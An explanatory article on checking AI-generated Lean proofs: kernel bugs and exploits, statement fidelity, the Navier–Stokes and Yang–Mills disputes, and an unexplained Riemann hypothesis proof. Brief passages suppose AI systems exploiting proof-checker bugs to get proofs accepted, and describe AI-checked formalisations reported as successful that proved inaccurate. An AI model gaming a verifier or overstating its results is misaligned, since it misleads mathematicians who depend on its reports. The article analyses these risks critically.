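3. The kernel works out the type of each part of the term from the types of the smaller parts inside it. If the term applies a function from proofs of A to proofs of B, the kernel confirms that the function has received a proof of A.
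4. If the type of the whole term matches the theorem's statement, the kernel accepts the proof.

The kernel doesn't search for proofs, so it can be much simpler than the programs that do. If a mistake in omega produces an invalid proof term, the kernel rejects it. The same applies to mistakes by a language model. In August 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude formalise Fermat's last theorem. Claude worked for eleven days and produced a proof 13 million lines long, for which people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem in Lean. A longer proof takes more computing time to check, but the kernel applies the same rules to every line.

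The kernel also accepts a few statements, called axioms, without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets an author treat related objects as equal, as when 1 o'clock and 13 o'clock count as the same hour. The third lets her pick an object from any collection that isn't empty. But an author can add any axiom she likes, including the theorem she is supposed to prove. She can also write `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on and shows whether its proof relies on `sorry`.

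That list can expose a bad proof. The security company Trail of Bits found a bug in a Lean library program that extracts part of a text. If the requested part starts far beyond the end of the text, the program's logical definition gives an empty text, as it should, but the compiled version, which runs directly on the processor, returned the whole text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how to prove from this mismatch that an empty text isn't empty. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a few more lines "proved" Fermat's last theorem. The kernel was not at fault. The proof used an option that accepts the results of compiled code, and `#print axioms` listed this as a fourth axiom.

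### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, published four questions on 12 November 2026 that people should ask about any machine-made Lean proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises them:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
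4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Anyone with a large enough computer can answer the second question by running the code. But code can compile without proving the theorem. A proof that contains `sorry` compiles with a warning, and one that adds an extra axiom compiles with no warning. Lean files can also contain programs that run during compilation, and a malicious program could interfere with the check.

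A tool called comparator deals with the third question. The person checking a proof writes a "challenge" file, which contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. The prover supplies a "solution" file. According to Lean's *Comparator* documentation, the tool compiles each file in isolation and exports the results as plain data. It then confirms that the statement and every definition behind it are the same in both files, so a prover can't pass by changing the meaning of "prime", for example. It also confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and finally runs the exported proof through the kernel.

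Comparator can't protect someone who poses the wrong challenge. Suppose a challenge has the form "the conjecture holds if and only if X", and the prover is meant to replace X with "true" or "false". The prover can instead replace X with the conjecture itself, and the kernel will accept a one-line proof that the conjecture holds if and only if it holds. The documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge leaves a definition open.

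The fourth question arose in practice in July 2026, when two bugs in Lean's kernel came to light within a week. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the 22 July release notes (Lean, 2026), a malicious program could use this bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. Comparator runs the two in separate processes. The other bug, which Ramana Kumar discovered, was worse. The kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, and according to the 28 July notes (Lean, 2026), an attacker could exploit this even through comparator.

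One defence is to check the proof again with a separately written program, as the referees of the four-colour proof did. Lean's official kernel is written in the programming language C++, and Lean (2026) lists other kernels written in Rust and in Lean itself.

Kumar's demonstration shows the limits of this defence. The Collatz conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, always leads to 1. Kumar produced a false disproof, and as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts, both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, an independent one, accepted it. The two kernels had different bugs. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, nanoda checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but failed to verify a name elsewhere in the proof. The developers of nanoda had fixed that bug a week before anyone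 reported the one in Lean, so only the older version of nanoda accepted the proof.

If two kernels each wrongly accept one faulty proof in a million, and their bugs are unrelated, a proof with an honest mistake would get past both about once in a trillion times. But someone who knows both bugs can write a single proof that exploits both, in which case the second kernel adds no protection. AI systems fall somewhere between these two cases. Even without intending to deceive, a system that keeps trying until Lean accepts its code could stumble on a bug and have no reason to avoid it.

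Some newer checkers come with a proof that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, were among the checkers that approved the Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A proof about a checker is much stronger evidence that it is reliable than a record of successful tests. It can't remove every assumption, though, because some program has to check that proof too, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system as strong as the ones these checkers rely on can prove its own consistency.

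For a proof that passes several up-to-date checkers, an undiscovered kernel bug is probably the least of the four worries. A commenter on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, also thought a wrongly coded statement was more likely than a kernel bug. Another replied that a swarm of unchecked AI agents could find a bug to exploit.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

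Terence Tao and Tanya Klowden use Fermat's last theorem to show how easily a statement can go wrong. The theorem says that if *n* is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$. In Lean it can look like this:

```lean
∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : Nat, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The three conditions in the middle are needed to exclude zero because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. If an author forgets them, the formal statement is false, since $0^n + 1^n = 1^n$. The kernel would then accept a valid disproof of what was meant to be Fermat's last theorem.

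Mathematicians would notice that mistake at once because they know the theorem is true. They could easily miss a mistake in an open conjecture, or one that makes a hard problem easy. In January 2026, someone claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids, using a formal statement from a collection that seems to have been largely AI-generated. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), Tomas Skrivan said he thought the statement was wrong and pointed out that it made the time *T* attached to a solution a real number. The prize problem asks about solutions that last forever, so a statement that allows a finite *T* could be far easier to prove.

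Lean's conventions can also cause mistakes. A function in Lean must return a value for every input, so 1 divided by 0 is 0, and 2 − 3 is also 0 if the numbers are natural. These conventions are harmless to someone who remembers them, but a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in Lean.

Even careful people make such mistakes. In Hales's project on the Kepler conjecture, the formal statement said that a packing of spheres fills at most a share $\pi/\sqrt{18} + c/r$ of a ball of radius $r$. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that N. Scharf noticed a flaw in 2017: the statement allowed a different $c$ for each packing, whereas the intended one required a single $c$ for all of them. "Everyone has a mother" differs from "someone is everyone's mother" in the same way. The mistake matters little here, since for any one packing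 $c/r$ still approaches zero as the ball grows, leaving the share that Kepler predicted.

AI systems now do much of this translation, a process called autoformalisation. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the task. In one, people supply a correct formal statement and a written proof, and the system succeeds if it produces any Lean proof that compiles. In the other, the system must translate the whole text, including the definitions and arguments, without changing its meaning.

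A system can produce a valid formal proof of a theorem even when the written proof it was given is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a correct theorem, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$, with a proof based on the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. That factorisation is wrong, since at $x = 0$ the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. The model produced a Lean proof that compiled, but it used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, so it did not confirm the original proof.

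The harder task has gone badly. In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified items. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results. One examined a book in which Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements, and found none that was accurate. Another found that in algebraic geometry the system had proved only what was already in Mathlib, the community's shared library of formal mathematics. Meta had relied mostly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful.

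### The Navier–Stokes mismatch

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks, roughly, whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that such a flow can "blow up", or stop being smooth after a finite time. The company released a 166-page paper and Lean code that it described as formalising the paper's results.

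Bastounis and colleagues compared some of the paper's intermediate results with the code and found that they differ. The simpler example is a lemma about a function $F$ on a square whose opposite edges are joined. An operation $N$ measures how fast a function changes in one fixed direction, and $N^{-1}$ reverses it. The lemma limits the size of the result:

$$\text{Paper:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad\qquad \text{Lean:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

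Here $\|F\|_{C^r}$ is the largest value reached by $F$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$, and $C_m$ and $K_m$ are constants. Controlling $m$ derivatives of the result requires controlling $m+4$ derivatives of $F$ in the paper and $m+5$ in the Lean code. The Lean lemma is weaker because it assumes more about $F$.

The difference comes from the proofs. Both split $F$ into waves of different frequencies. Reversing $N$ can enlarge a wave of frequency $k$ by a factor of about $k$, while each extra controlled derivative of $F$ improves the estimate by the same factor. With four extra derivatives, the estimates fall off like $1/k^3$, and with five, like $1/k^4$. The number of waves with frequency near $k$ grows in proportion to $k$, so the sum of the estimates behaves like the sum of $1/k^2$ in the paper and $1/k^3$ in Lean. Both sums are finite, so four derivatives are enough and the Lean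 proof used one more than it needed.

In the second example, neither bound simply replaces the other. It comes from a proof that two solutions of the equations must be the same. Let $B$ measure the size of the difference between them in a region of radius $R$, and $A$ how sharply that difference varies. Leaving out a constant factor, the paper bounds a quantity involving the pressure by

$$\frac{B^{3/2}+B^{1/2}}{R} + \frac{B^{3/4}}{R^{7/4}},$$

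while the Lean code bounds it by

$$\frac{(B^{1/2}+1)(AR+1)}{R^2} + \frac{B^{3/4}}{R^{7/4}}.$$

The last term is the same in both. The Lean bound also depends on $A$ because, instead of a standard theorem that the paper cites, the Lean proof uses a different inequality that involves an extra derivative.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. According to the same article, OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

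The two sides hardly disagree about the theorem. If the final Lean statement is right, blow-up happens, but the argument the kernel certified is different from the one people will read. A mathematician who uses the paper's pressure bound in her own work can't cite the Lean code in its support, and has to check that part of the paper as she would any other. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on 20 November, so the question of blow-up may soon depend less on OpenAI's proof.

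### What the theorem on translation implies

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about why faithful translation is hard. A textbook might define $n$ as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, set $r = 1/(n+1)$, and then state that $(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1$. The statement is trivial if $r$ exists. But if the equation has a solution for every natural number, no such $n$ exists, so $r$ is undefined and the statement doesn't refer to any number.

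The equation $x + y - n = 0$ always has the solution $x = n$, $y = 0$, so $r$ doesn't exist. In Lean, however, the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers is 0 by convention. A careless translation therefore gives $n = 0$ and $r = 1$, and the kernel accepts a proof that 4 = 4.

According to the theorem, no program can determine for every such equation whether $r$ exists, not even one that could solve the halting problem. That problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it in general. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that no AI system can guarantee either a faithful translation or a correct refusal for every text.

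This rules out a perfect translator, but it doesn't establish how often a good one would fail on the texts that mathematicians actually write. Similarly, AI systems prove theorems even though no program can decide every mathematical statement. People face the same limit, since a human translator can't determine in every case whether $r$ exists. The evidence that OpenAI's code differs from its paper comes from comparing the two, not from the theorem.

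The theorem also depends on a strict notion of faithfulness. A careful translator doesn't need to know whether $r$ exists. She can write "if there is a smallest such $n$, then…", or state its existence as a separate claim and mark it with `sorry`. Either translation makes the textbook's assumption explicit, so someone can try to prove it. But no program can determine in every case whether the assumption is true.

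### The Yang–Mills dispute

The disagreement over another OpenAI result is about what "exists" means. Yang–Mills theory is part of the mathematics behind modern particle physics. Another Millennium Prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object and has a mass gap, meaning its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists. It kept the 1,147-page document private and left its release to five physicists. Hindustan Times reports that they first wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct. They later published the Lean code for pure Yang–Mills theory with their own validation and assessment.

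Critics object that the proof establishes a much weaker kind of existence than the announcement suggested. A common way to construct such a theory is to replace continuous space with a grid, where everything is well defined, and then make the grid finer and finer. A compactness argument can show that some selection of these approximations approaches a limit, but it may reveal very little about that limit. Every approximate theory could have a mass gap without the limit having one, just as the numbers 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on are all greater than zero but their limit is zero.

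In their official description of the problem, Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten "specifically exclude weak-existence (compactness) as the solution to the existence part" unless other methods establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. According to the objection, OpenAI's proof is a weak-existence proof and doesn't establish those properties.

OpenAI's announcement described existence as only part of the prize problem, so the company can fairly say that it never claimed the mass gap. The physicists' validation supports the correctness of what the code proves. But neither point answers the objection, because Jaffe and Witten excluded this kind of proof from the existence part as well. A kernel can confirm that a limit exists, but it can't determine whether that limit counts as the existence of Yang–Mills theory, because people set that criterion in an English document.

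### Three layers of verification

Kallel and El Louadi divide the checking of a mathematical result into three layers. Validity means the proof establishes the formal statement. Fidelity means this statement matches the question people intended to ask. Significance covers whether the result is new and matters. The Collatz disproof failed on validity, and the dispute over Yang–Mills is about fidelity. Kallel and El Louadi claim machines can take over only the checking of validity.

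The evidence comes from ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 with Lean proofs. The proof files are 379 times as large as the statement files, so an expert has to read only about a quarter of one per cent of the code to judge whether the statements match the intended results. But the statements contain 218 definitions of their own, often for ideas that Mathlib already defines, and a reader has to compare each one with the standard meaning. OpenAI's records describe the whole release as "agent-reviewed", which suggests, but doesn't prove, that no human expert had made these comparisons.

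Kallel and El Louadi support the claim itself with an argument they trace to the philosopher James Fetzer. A machine can compare a formal statement with an informal question only if someone first formalizes the question. Someone must then judge whether this formal version matches the question. A second formal version would raise the same problem, so the process can end only when a person judges that some formal statement means what she intended.

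The argument shows that fidelity can't have the kind of guarantee that a kernel gives for validity, but it doesn't rule out machines judging fidelity. Like a person, a language model can read an English question and a Lean statement side by side without first translating the question. Whether its judgement is reliable has to be tested, and the evidence so far is mixed. Meta's AI checkers missed serious errors. GPT-6 Astra described both mismatches in the Navier–Stokes code in a little over three minutes each, but Bastounis and colleagues had told it where to look.

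Machines can also reduce how much people have to judge. If a file contains its own definition of a group, a Lean proof can show that this definition is equivalent to the one in Mathlib, which many mathematicians have read and used. An author can also prove simple consequences of a new definition, for example that a definition of "prime" includes 2, 3 and 5 but not 1. The kernel checks these proofs. People still have to judge the library's definitions, but not again for every new theorem.

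One of Kallel and El Louadi's main examples fits their theory poorly. Among the ten results was a counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes about certain infinite groups. A critic claimed that the groups in the proof lack a property that the conjecture requires, and the dispute was still unresolved four weeks later. But by Kallel and El Louadi's own account, the formal statement includes this property and defines it in the standard way. If so, a valid proof of the statement establishes that the groups have the property, and the objection is about validity, which a kernel can check. They raise a better question about another property in the statement, whose definition may cover only some of the cases that mathematicians intend. That question is about fidelity, and an expert would have to read the 223-line statement to answer it.

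## Proofs that are certain but not yet understood

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper explaining the argument. Within a day, independent specialists confirmed that the code was valid and proved the right statement. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, Alpöge admitted that he didn't yet understand all of the proof.

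### What the hypothesis says

The hypothesis is about the zeta function. For any number $s$ greater than 1, there are two ways to write it:

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots = \frac{1}{1-2^{-s}} \times \frac{1}{1-3^{-s}} \times \frac{1}{1-5^{-s}} \times \cdots$$

The sum uses every whole number and the product uses only the primes, so mathematicians can turn facts about the function into facts about primes. Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have the form $a + bi$, where $i^2 = -1$. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called its "trivial" zeros. Riemann proposed that $a$ is one half at all the other zeros.

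If he was right, the primes are spread out about as evenly as they could be. For example, a standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below a million. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, this estimate is wrong by less than 550. The actual number is 78,498, so the error is 130. More generally, he showed that the error in the estimate for primes below $x$ is less than $\sqrt{x}\,\ln x/(8\pi)$ for any $x$ from 2,657 upwards, if the hypothesis is true.

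The *generalised* Riemann hypothesis is the same claim about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. One of them is $1 - 1/3^s + 1/5^s - 1/7^s + \dots$, which mathematicians use to compare the primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 with those that leave 3.

### What the specialists confirmed

The Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement on 21 November. As Torres describes it, two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is the one that Mathlib already contained under the name `RiemannHypothesis`:

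```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0) (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In English, it reads: "Let *s* be a complex number where the zeta function is zero. If *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, and is not 1, then its real part is one half." The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean has to assign it one.

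This definition is unusually good evidence that the formal statement means what people intended. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported on it more than a year and a half before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the problem easier. OpenAI's August results, by contrast, relied on many definitions of their own.

The joint statement is about the classical hypothesis. The main evidence for the generalised one comes from Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who published records of his own checks. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. These theorems include the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not similar conjectures about wider families of functions.

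Sutherland also ran other checkers. One of them, lean4lean, initially stopped on five of the files because they exceeded its limit on computing steps, but accepted them when he raised the limit. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, he also tested whether the result could be used to prove other statements equivalent to the hypothesis. This helps check the definition, because a mistake in it would probably have a consequence that a number theorist would recognise as wrong.

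The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers \$1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as "Unsolved" on 22 November. The institute considers a solution only after it has appeared in a qualifying outlet, at least two more years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. Even if a paper had appeared in January 2027, the institute could not have awarded the prize before January 2029. Its president, Martin Bridson, nonetheless called the announcement one of "historic significance", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

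On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's rival proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. The 940-page draft was in ordinary mathematical language, and Vakil released it a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later, he added that several people had found problems in it using AI models. The only proof mathematicians could rely on was therefore still one they could not read.

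### From 17 million lines to 15 steps

Alpöge's note put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* called this a good reason for releasing only the code. On 23 November, Alpöge said the figure was a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he finds large numbers extremely funny and hadn't expected anyone to take this one literally. He also said he hadn't wanted a sloppy AI-written account attached to the problem, and conceded that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

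None of the checks relied on the page count, so the joke doesn't weaken the proof, but it does undermine the claim that the argument was too long for anyone to write down readably. It also spoiled at least one later estimate. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* scaled down the 250,000 pages to calculate that a shorter version of the code would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of mathematics.

The final argument took up only 6.6% of the code, according to rh-trim, a volunteer project described by ITHome. The rest built the tools the argument needed, many of them from established theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib. Deleting unused code removed only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

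On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two versions they had made with Claude, both of which prove the same five theorems as the original. One has about 300,000 lines and comes with a guide for readers. The other has about 76,000 lines and was made only to be short. Sernau said he had expanded the definitions to produce one long, flat proof, looked for steps he could simplify, and then compressed it again. Some parts needed new arguments. Claude wrote all the code and the guide, and at the time of release no mathematician had read either version through.

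Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has made more progress with the ideas. He used Claude and two other AI systems to write an account of the proof, which Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* describes as 265 pages long and incomplete. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that it sets out the core of the argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by a high power of some number but can't be very large.

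A simple example shows why those two requirements conflict. A whole number that is divisible by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ and lies between −1,000 and 1,000 can only be 0. The proof uses the same kind of conflict, with much more complicated objects, to get estimates connected with the 1/2 in the Riemann hypothesis.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes at length from a note in which Alpöge traces the idea to an argument by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov proved an easier relative of the hypothesis that concerns polynomials instead of whole numbers. A polynomial of degree 60 has at most 60 roots, counting a triple root as three. If Stepanov could construct one in which every solution of his problem was a triple root, there could be at most 20 solutions. This is hard to copy for whole numbers because mathematicians detect repeated roots with derivatives, which whole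 numbers don't have. Alpöge and Claude instead used a chain of "theta lifts", which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with working out how long the chain should be.

By the end of November there were also two much longer accounts in ordinary mathematical language, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. Root.cz notes that AI did a significant share of the work on them and that no independent person had fully reviewed either. Such a review would have to check the argument and compare the text with the code, because Bastounis and colleagues found a mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof.

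### What people can do with an unexplained theorem

Campante, in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, asks what use knowledge is if people can't understand it well enough to apply it. Some uses of this proof don't require understanding it. Thousands of published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis or a generalisation of it, and many of them now hold without that assumption.

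One example is a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller devised in 1976. It runs a short calculation with several different starting numbers, called bases. Eric Bach later showed that if the generalised hypothesis is true, a number $n$ that passes for every base up to $2(\ln n)^2$ must be prime. For a number with 100 digits, that means about 106,000 bases. A programmer can now rely on this test without knowing anything about theta lifts. (Since 2002 there has been another efficient test that never depended on the hypothesis, so the practical gain is small.)

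Other uses do require someone to understand the method. The decimal expansion of 1/7 is 0.142857142857…, which repeats after six digits, the longest cycle possible for 7. Christopher Hooley proved in 1967 that infinitely many primes have the longest possible cycle, provided a version of the hypothesis holds for certain systems of numbers larger than the ordinary fractions. The November proof doesn't cover those systems. Knowing that it is correct doesn't help us judge whether its method could be extended to them, because that depends on why the method works.

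Long before AI systems could write proofs, mathematicians and philosophers had explained what a proof offers beyond certainty. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston argued that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one part of this. He recalled that in the 1970s he quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, most people had left the field, because they thought he was about to finish it and because his papers gave the results without conveying how he thought. When he turned to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching people his way of thinking, and others then built on the work.

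Yehuda Rav argued in *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999) that proofs are valuable mainly for the methods they contain, and that the statement of a theorem is little more than a label for its proof. He imagined a machine called Pythiagora that could tell anyone, instantly and infallibly, whether a conjecture was true, such as the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. But attempts to prove that conjecture led to sieve methods, which number theorists now use on many other problems, and people who already had the answer might never have developed them.

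Alpöge's code gives mathematicians more than Pythiagora would, because it contains methods they can extract. But until someone does, a mathematician who knows only that a kernel accepted the code has learned about as much as she would have from Pythiagora.

### A proof that explains

Some proofs that people can easily follow still leave them wondering why the theorem is true. A standard example is the formula for adding the whole numbers from 1 to $n$:

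$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

One proof uses induction, which shows that a claim holds for 1 and that whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. For $n = 1$, both sides equal 1. Now suppose the formula is right for some $n$. Adding the next number, $n+1$, gives

$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2} + (n+1) = \frac{(n+1)(n+2)}{2},$$

which is the same formula with $n+1$ in place of $n$. So it holds for 2, then for 3, and so on for every whole number.

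The other proof extends the pairing that Gauss used for the numbers up to 100. Call the sum $S$ and write it twice, the second time backwards:

$$\begin{aligned} S &= 1 + 2 + \dots + (n-1) + n\\ S &= n + (n-1) + \dots + 2 + 1\end{aligned}$$

Each column adds up to $n+1$, and there are $n$ columns. So $2S = n(n+1)$, and halving this gives the formula.

Both proofs are correct, and Lean's kernel would accept a formal version of either. But the induction only confirms a formula that was already known, while the pairing produces the formula and shows where each part comes from. The pairing also lets a reader predict which other sums the method works for. It works for 3 + 7 + 11 + 15 + 19 because those numbers are evenly spaced, so the five columns each add up to 22 and the sum is 5 × 22 ÷ 2 = 55. It doesn't work for 1 + 4 + 9 + 16, because the columns add up to 17, 13, 13 and 17.

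The philosopher Mark Steiner proposed a similar test in 1978. He thought that in an explanatory proof, the result depends on some characteristic property, and we can see how the theorem changes when we change that property. Here the property is the even spacing.

Marc Lange argued in 2009 that proofs by induction generally don't explain their results. The usual induction proof of a formula starts from $n = 1$ and works upwards, but one could also start from $n = 5$ and work both upwards and downwards. If the usual proof explains the case of 5 partly by the case of 1, the other version would explain the case of 1 partly by the case of 5, and two facts can't explain each other. One could reply that the version starting from 5 is contrived, while the usual one follows the way we build up the whole numbers by adding 1. There is still no agreed definition of an explanatory proof, and what counts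 as one may depend partly on the reader.

### What mathematicians asked for in 2026

At a Stanford symposium in the spring, Tao had called the missing work "proof digestion", which means simplifying a proof, explaining it to others, and connecting it with earlier work and future questions. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) reports that he suggested judging success by whether someone can give a talk about a proof and take questions. This is a stricter test than reading the proof aloud, because a question may concern a case that the proof doesn't mention.

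On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a joint statement. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, they called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and described the goals of the AI companies and mathematicians as "severely misaligned".

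Until recently, nobody could solve a famous mathematical problem without finding a new method or connection, so a solution was reliable evidence that someone understood something new. Other mathematicians then spent years learning the new idea through talks, papers and conversation. If an AI system can produce a solution without any person learning the method, the solution is no longer evidence of human understanding, and rewarding people or companies for solutions no longer rewards that understanding.

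More than 7,400 researchers endorsed the statement within days, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The medallists asked mathematicians, companies and society at large to address the problem urgently, but this demand was vague, and others were more specific. The graduate student Tasmin Chu wanted mathematicians to boycott the use of AI to prove new theorems. Sanderson (2026) proposed in *If math is more than proof* that universities and colleagues give academic credit for a new "motivated explanation", much as they do for solving an open problem.

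Sanderson's proposal would reward the work of explanation that machine-made proofs leave undone. The main difficulty is judging that work. Mathematicians can usually agree on whether a problem was open and whether someone has solved it, but they may disagree about whether an explanation is illuminating. Tao's test could help, since colleagues could check whether people who had studied the explanation could answer new questions.

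The complaints grew louder after OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of AI-generated mathematics on 6 October. Reports differ on how many results the release contained. Understanding AI gives 706, while Torres cites Quanta's figure of 377 and its report that most came from a single prompt. The size of the release alone made it hard to understand. One group of specialists spending a month on each of 706 results would need almost 59 years.

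Speed was also a problem for verification. Buzzard pointed out in November that many of the October results had not yet gone through the stricter Lean checks. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that people have found faults in some of OpenAI's Lean proofs. So mathematicians couldn't assume that the results were correct and only needed to be understood.

Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that Tao thought the rush was harming young mathematicians, who could lose years of work when a company solved their problem first. He also feared that companies were using mathematics mainly to test their models. He and others wanted universities to put more weight on oral defences, where students must show that they understand the work they submit.

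Torres describes how, on 20 November, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people understood them. The best understood was a readable proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up. Next came a readable but incomplete proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, and last was Alpöge's proof, which existed only in Lean. The ranking had little to do with how certain the results were, since the proof people understood least was the one that proof checkers had examined most thoroughly within a day.

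Several number theorists criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he didn't fully understand. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that Brian Conrad called this "frankly completely outrageous" and that Andrew Granville thought Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account first. They have a point about credit and courtesy, because Alpöge left much of the work of explaining his result to other people. But if Alpöge had kept the code private until he understood it, Rubinstein couldn't have started his own account, which had a second version ready two days after the announcement.

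### Whether understanding catches up

Mathematicians sometimes absorb a machine-assisted result quickly. In August 2026, Alpöge and Furman used Claude to prove that more than two thirds of the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of one half. The earlier record was slightly more than 5/12, or about 42%. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri from September and an October paper by Knausgård that raised the proportion to 67.35%.

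Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, then gave another proof based on older papers by Bombieri and by Murty and Zaharescu. He asks whether someone could have combined their methods to get the two-thirds result 26 years before Claude did, and his proof suggests so. Within three months, people had a new route to the theorem and had learned something about methods they already had.

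Some of this work proves something that the November proof doesn't. The Riemann hypothesis puts every non-trivial zero on the line, but it doesn't imply that each zero is "simple", meaning not a repeated root. The August result and its successors show that at least two thirds of the zeros are both on the line and simple.

This case gives some reason for optimism, but it was an easy one because specialists could read the August paper and Ye could rebuild the result from methods that they already knew. The November proof combines much of modern number theory, including areas that Alpöge says he hasn't mastered. HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* quotes the mathematician Abhishek Saha, who expected that mathematicians working together could reduce it to under 10,000 readable pages and perhaps under 1,000, though he didn't expect this to be easy.

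Mathematicians can also come to understand a result after they have accepted it. Shing-Tung Yau, another Fields medallist, compares the new situation to physics, chemistry and biology, where researchers often find a result first and work out the reasons later. HK01's *黎曼猜想迎突破 丘成桐稱震動全世界* reports that he expects mathematics to become more like these sciences. A secure result can make the search for reasons easier, because researchers know there is something to explain.

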